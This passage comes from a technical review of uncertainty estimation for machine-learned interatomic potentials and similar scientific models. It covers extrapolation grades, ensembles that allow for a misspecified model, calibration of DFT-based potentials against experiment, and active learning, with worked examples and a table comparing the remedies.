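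The gain in coverage was also modest, since a variational ensemble already covered 89% to 100% of the unfamiliar cases. The best result was on the resistance of yacht hulls, where coverage outside the training data rose from 89% to 100% and the ranges were only 1.2 times as wide as the middle 90% of outcomes. The upper curve is an extrapolation beyond the most distant calibration case, so full coverage in these tests does not guarantee full coverage at greater distances.

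### Extrapolation grades

An extrapolation grade compares a new arrangement of atoms with the training set and needs no true values. The usual grade for interatomic potentials comes from D-optimality, a method for choosing informative measurements. For a potential that describes each atom's surroundings by *n* numbers, called features, it works like this:

1. Choose the *n* training atoms whose feature vectors span the largest volume.
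2. Write the new atom's feature vector as a weighted sum of theirs.
3. The grade γ is the largest weight, ignoring signs.

Suppose there are two features and the chosen atoms are (2, 0) and (0, 4). A new atom at (3, 2) equals 1.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second, so its grade γ is 1.5. If it replaced the first atom, the volume would grow by a factor of 1.5. Chemists therefore count a grade above 1 as extrapolation.

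This rule did poorly in a recent test on alloys. In *Benchmarking Chemically Scalable Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Large-Scale Simulations of Multicomponent Alloys*, Shuang, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained potentials on 16 metals and their two-metal alloys. On separate test data, the grade correlated poorly with the force error, and the threshold of 1 did not reliably separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Disagreement among eight potentials was a better guide to accuracy.

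Shuang and colleagues attribute unreliable warnings to gaps inside the outer boundary of the training data. For example, if a model has the two features 1 and *x*, and its training points lie between 0 and 1 and between 9 and 10, the chosen points are 0 and 10. A new point at 5 combines half of each, so its grade is only 0.5, although the nearest training point is 4 away. *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) finds both missed cases and false alarms when a training set mixes different kinds of structure. It proposes sorting the data into clusters and computing a separate grade for each.

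*A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) also uses clusters, but for foundation potentials, which cover much of the periodic table. For each element, the method sorts the training atoms into clusters and measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new atom to the nearest cluster. The grade γ is this distance divided by a threshold that only 2% to 5% of the training atoms exceed, so γ = 1 again marks the boundary.

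The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the actual force error. The familiar data come from the same collection as the training set, and the unfamiliar data come from a different one.

| Measure | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimality on the network's last hidden layer | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| D-optimality on new features | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| D-optimality on new features, by cluster | 0.28 | 0.51 |
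| Mahalanobis grade on new features, by cluster | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Disagreement among three potentials | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Better features and better clusters both helped, which supports the explanation from the alloy study. The ensemble still performed much better, but it requires training three models and running all three for each prediction. The new grade adds at most about 6% to a simulation's computing time.

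Another set of features gave a high correlation of 0.60 on the unfamiliar data, but its grade failed to flag stretched crystals in all six elements tested. Those features shrink towards zero as an atom's neighbours move out of range, and zero lies inside the spread of the training data. Lysogorskiy and colleagues fixed this by adding the overall size of the feature vector as a separate feature.

Distance from the training data separated good predictions from bad ones best when the test data ranged from ordinary to extreme. One foundation potential flagged 29% of the atoms in a new, more varied dataset. The average force error was 8.4 electronvolts per ångström for the flagged atoms and 0.12 for the others, although a few extreme arrangements inflated the first figure. On crystals close to the training data, discarding the flagged fifth reduced the average energy error only from 17.7 to 16.3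 meV per atom.

The typical error levelled off at very high grades, so distance no longer indicated the size of the error there. Distance also does not show whether the changed input affects the prediction, as with temperature in the gravity-wave networks for fronts. Lysogorskiy and colleagues accept that converting a grade into a probable error requires independent reference calculations of the kind the user will need.

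### Ensembles that allow for a wrong model

More data makes a Bayesian posterior narrower even if no setting of the weights fits the data. Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* that this is the main problem for many potentials. DFT results have almost no noise, and training sets are large, so most of the remaining error comes from the limited form of the potential.

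The new method finds the parameters that would reproduce each training value exactly. Suppose the model is *y* = *wx* and the data are *y* = *x*² at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The three points require *w* = 1, 2 and 3 respectively, while the best overall fit is *w* = 2.57. If the modeller keeps repeating the same three measurements, the Bayesian posterior shrinks towards 2.57. The new method instead keeps the whole range from 1 to 3. At *x* = 2 it predicts a value between 2 and 6, a range that includes the true value of 4.

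A real potential has many parameters, so many settings reproduce any one training value. For each value, the method picks the setting that also fits the rest of the data best. It then draws a box around all the chosen settings and samples potentials evenly from it.

Perez and colleagues tested this on tungsten, using about 130,000 energies and forces for training and 500 sampled potentials. The true value lay outside the full range of the 500 predictions for 2.1% of test energies and 3.3% of test forces. They then computed properties not explicitly included in the training data. The DFT values always lay inside the range of predictions, though the accuracy of the standard deviation varied between properties.

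| Property of tungsten | Average ratio of error to standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Energy of different crystal structures | 1.21 |
| Energy of an extra atom squeezed into the crystal | 0.99 |
| Resistance to compression | 0.89 |
| Volume of different crystal structures | 0.52 |
| Surface energy | 0.24 |

Correct Gaussian error bars would give a value of about 0.8, so the actual error bars were about a third too narrow for the energies of crystal structures and more than three times too wide for surfaces. The silicon ensembles were much further off, with errors reaching five times the stated uncertainty.

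The tungsten test was less of an extrapolation than the silicon one, because its training set was designed to cover a very broad range of atomic arrangements. Parameters that account for the errors inside the data may not account for those outside it. In the one-parameter example, the range at *x* = 4, which is beyond the data, runs from 4 to 12, but the true value is 16.

Perez and colleagues also applied the method to MACE-MPA-0, a foundation potential, by fitting a simple linear correction on top of it. Only 1% of test energies fell outside the range. But the test structures came from a dataset that was part of MACE-MPA-0's training data, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method works on new materials.

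### Calibrating against experiment

All of these remedies for potentials treat DFT as the truth, but a potential that reproduces DFT perfectly also reproduces its errors. *Errors that matter* (Kellner, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) compares measured cohesive energies, the energies needed to pull solids apart into single atoms, with those calculated using PBE, a common version of DFT. The typical error was 260 meV per atom, while potentials often match DFT on familiar structures to within about 10 meV. An error bar that covers only the potential's error relative to DFT could therefore be more than twenty times too narrow when the prediction is compared with experiment.

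To estimate the larger gap, between predictions and experiment, Kellner and colleagues trained five potentials on five versions of DFT. Their model is a weighted average of the five, with weights that add up to one. They fitted a Gaussian distribution over the weights to make laboratory measurements of 222 molecules and 44 solids as probable as possible. Drawing weights from this distribution gives a spread of predictions, which estimates the error against experiment.

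In cross-validation, the error bars were about the right size for three of the four measured properties. For cohesive energies, the smaller error bars were too narrow by a factor of about two. Kellner and colleagues also excluded outliers from the calibration fit, including solid noble gases that the potentials could not hold together.

A harder test used the densities and structures of 21 liquids. The calibration had not included any of them in liquid form. Larger uncertainties generally went with larger errors across a more than tenfold range, and the model was as accurate as the best single potential. This is good evidence that the calibration carries over from solids and molecules to liquids. For a few liquids, the error bars on the structure were too narrow. Kellner and colleagues attribute this to errors in the measurements, which earlier literature had questioned, but confirming this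 would require new measurements.

The spread can't reveal an error that every version of DFT shares. If all five potentials give the same energy, every weighted average gives that energy too, so the estimated uncertainty is zero even if that energy is wrong. The five versions are also closely related. Three are variants of PBE, and the other two differ only in a correction for weak long-range attraction.

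Other fields face the same gap between simulation and nature. A closure that matches a detailed simulation inherits that simulation's errors, and AI weather models trained on ERA5 learn from cyclones whose winds are weaker than in reality.

### Collecting data where the model is uncertain

Active learning uses the error bars to choose new training data. Chepkasov and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, describe a loop of four steps:

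1. Generate candidates, for example by running a simulation with the current model.
2. Select the candidates that look most informative.
3. Run the slow reference calculation on them.
4. Retrain the model with the results and start again.

*Active learning of linearly parametrized interatomic potentials* (2016) describes an early version, which selected a small training set from an existing database. Training on this set gave slightly higher typical errors than training on the whole database, but the largest errors were much smaller.

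The loop often saves a lot of computation. *Active Learning for Neural PDE Solvers* (Musekamp, Kalimuthu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on networks that replace simulations of fluids and waves. Compared with choosing training data at random, it cut the average error by up to 71%. On two of the equations, it reached lower errors with a quarter of the data. The largest errors fell most, while the median error sometimes rose.

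In experiments by Musekamp and colleagues, taking the most uncertain candidates was sometimes worse than choosing at random, because the batch can contain many near-copies of one difficult case. Drawing candidates at random, with a higher probability for uncertain ones, worked better. Two networks were enough to estimate the uncertainty, although the correlation between estimated uncertainty and error ranged from 0.41 to 0.94 across equations. The candidates and test cases came from the same distribution, so the results don't show how the loop performs on cases from a different one.

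Results for interatomic potentials are more mixed. *Active Learning Strategies for Efficient Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials Across Diverse Material Systems* (2026) reports moderate gains across four kinds of material from choosing structures with uncertain predictions, and equal or larger gains from choosing varied structures. In *Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026), choosing for variety gave energy errors 3 to 10 times smaller than random choice on test data similar to the training data. On an independent test set, it made force predictions for carbon less accurate, probably because the training set contained too many distorted structures. *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2022) reports a case in which structures chosen by an ensemble did 5% worse than randomly chosen ones, and rightly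 insists on comparing such methods with random choice.

The gain can also depend on the conditions in which the user tests the model. Lysogorskiy and colleagues pushed a simulation of aluminium towards arrangements with a high extrapolation grade and added 200 of them to the training set. The force error for liquid aluminium was then 18.4 meV per ångström, compared with 37.9 when they added 200 arrangements from an ordinary simulation instead. Below about 700 K, the ordinary arrangements gave slightly better results.

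Active learning tends to miss cases where the model is wrong but its uncertainty is low. The model trained without strong cyclones produced forecasts of Hurricane Lee that were all wrong in the same way, so a loop that selects cases where forecasts disagree would have been unlikely to select that storm. Repeating the loop does not help until the uncertainty everywhere else has fallen even lower.

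A modeller can reduce this risk by choosing some candidates at random. If 2% of the candidates lie in a region of confident errors, 50 random picks have a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Retraining on a month of data from the warmer climate worked for the gravity-wave network because the researchers chose that month for its climate, not for the network's uncertainty. Neither approach helps if the pool of candidates contains no examples of the problem.

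### Which remedy suits which problem?

| Remedy | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Held-out cases with true values | The right average size on those cases | A wrong ranking of errors |
| Conformal prediction | Calibration cases exchangeable with the new ones | Average coverage | Poor coverage for particular inputs; any shift |
| Weighted conformal prediction | A known density ratio and overlapping data | Average coverage after a change of inputs | Regions without calibration data; a changed relation |
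| Extrapolation grade | Training inputs and suitable features | Nothing about the error | The size of the error; gaps in the data, unless it uses clusters |
| Misspecification-aware ensemble | Nearly noise-free data, and more data than parameters | A range of parameters that can reproduce each training value | New kinds of error outside the data |
| Calibration against experiment | Measurements and several versions of the simulation | Nothing outside the measured cases | Errors that all versions share |
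| Active learning | A reference calculation on demand | Nothing about the error | Confident errors; cases missing from the pool |

A chemist moving to a new range of pressures could combine several of these methods. An extrapolation grade would show which structures are unfamiliar, and the chemist could use an ensemble to choose some of them for new DFT calculations. The chemist would also need to pick a few dozen structures at random from the new range and keep them out of the training set. The errors on those structures can then set the width of conformal intervals for the new range.

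Structures picked for their high uncertainty can't be used for calibration, because they are not exchangeable with the structures the chemist will simulate later. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers methods that correct for such choices, but using a separate random sample is simpler. The guarantee from that sample still concerns agreement with DFT, so the chemist also needs measurements to find out how accurate DFT is at those pressures.
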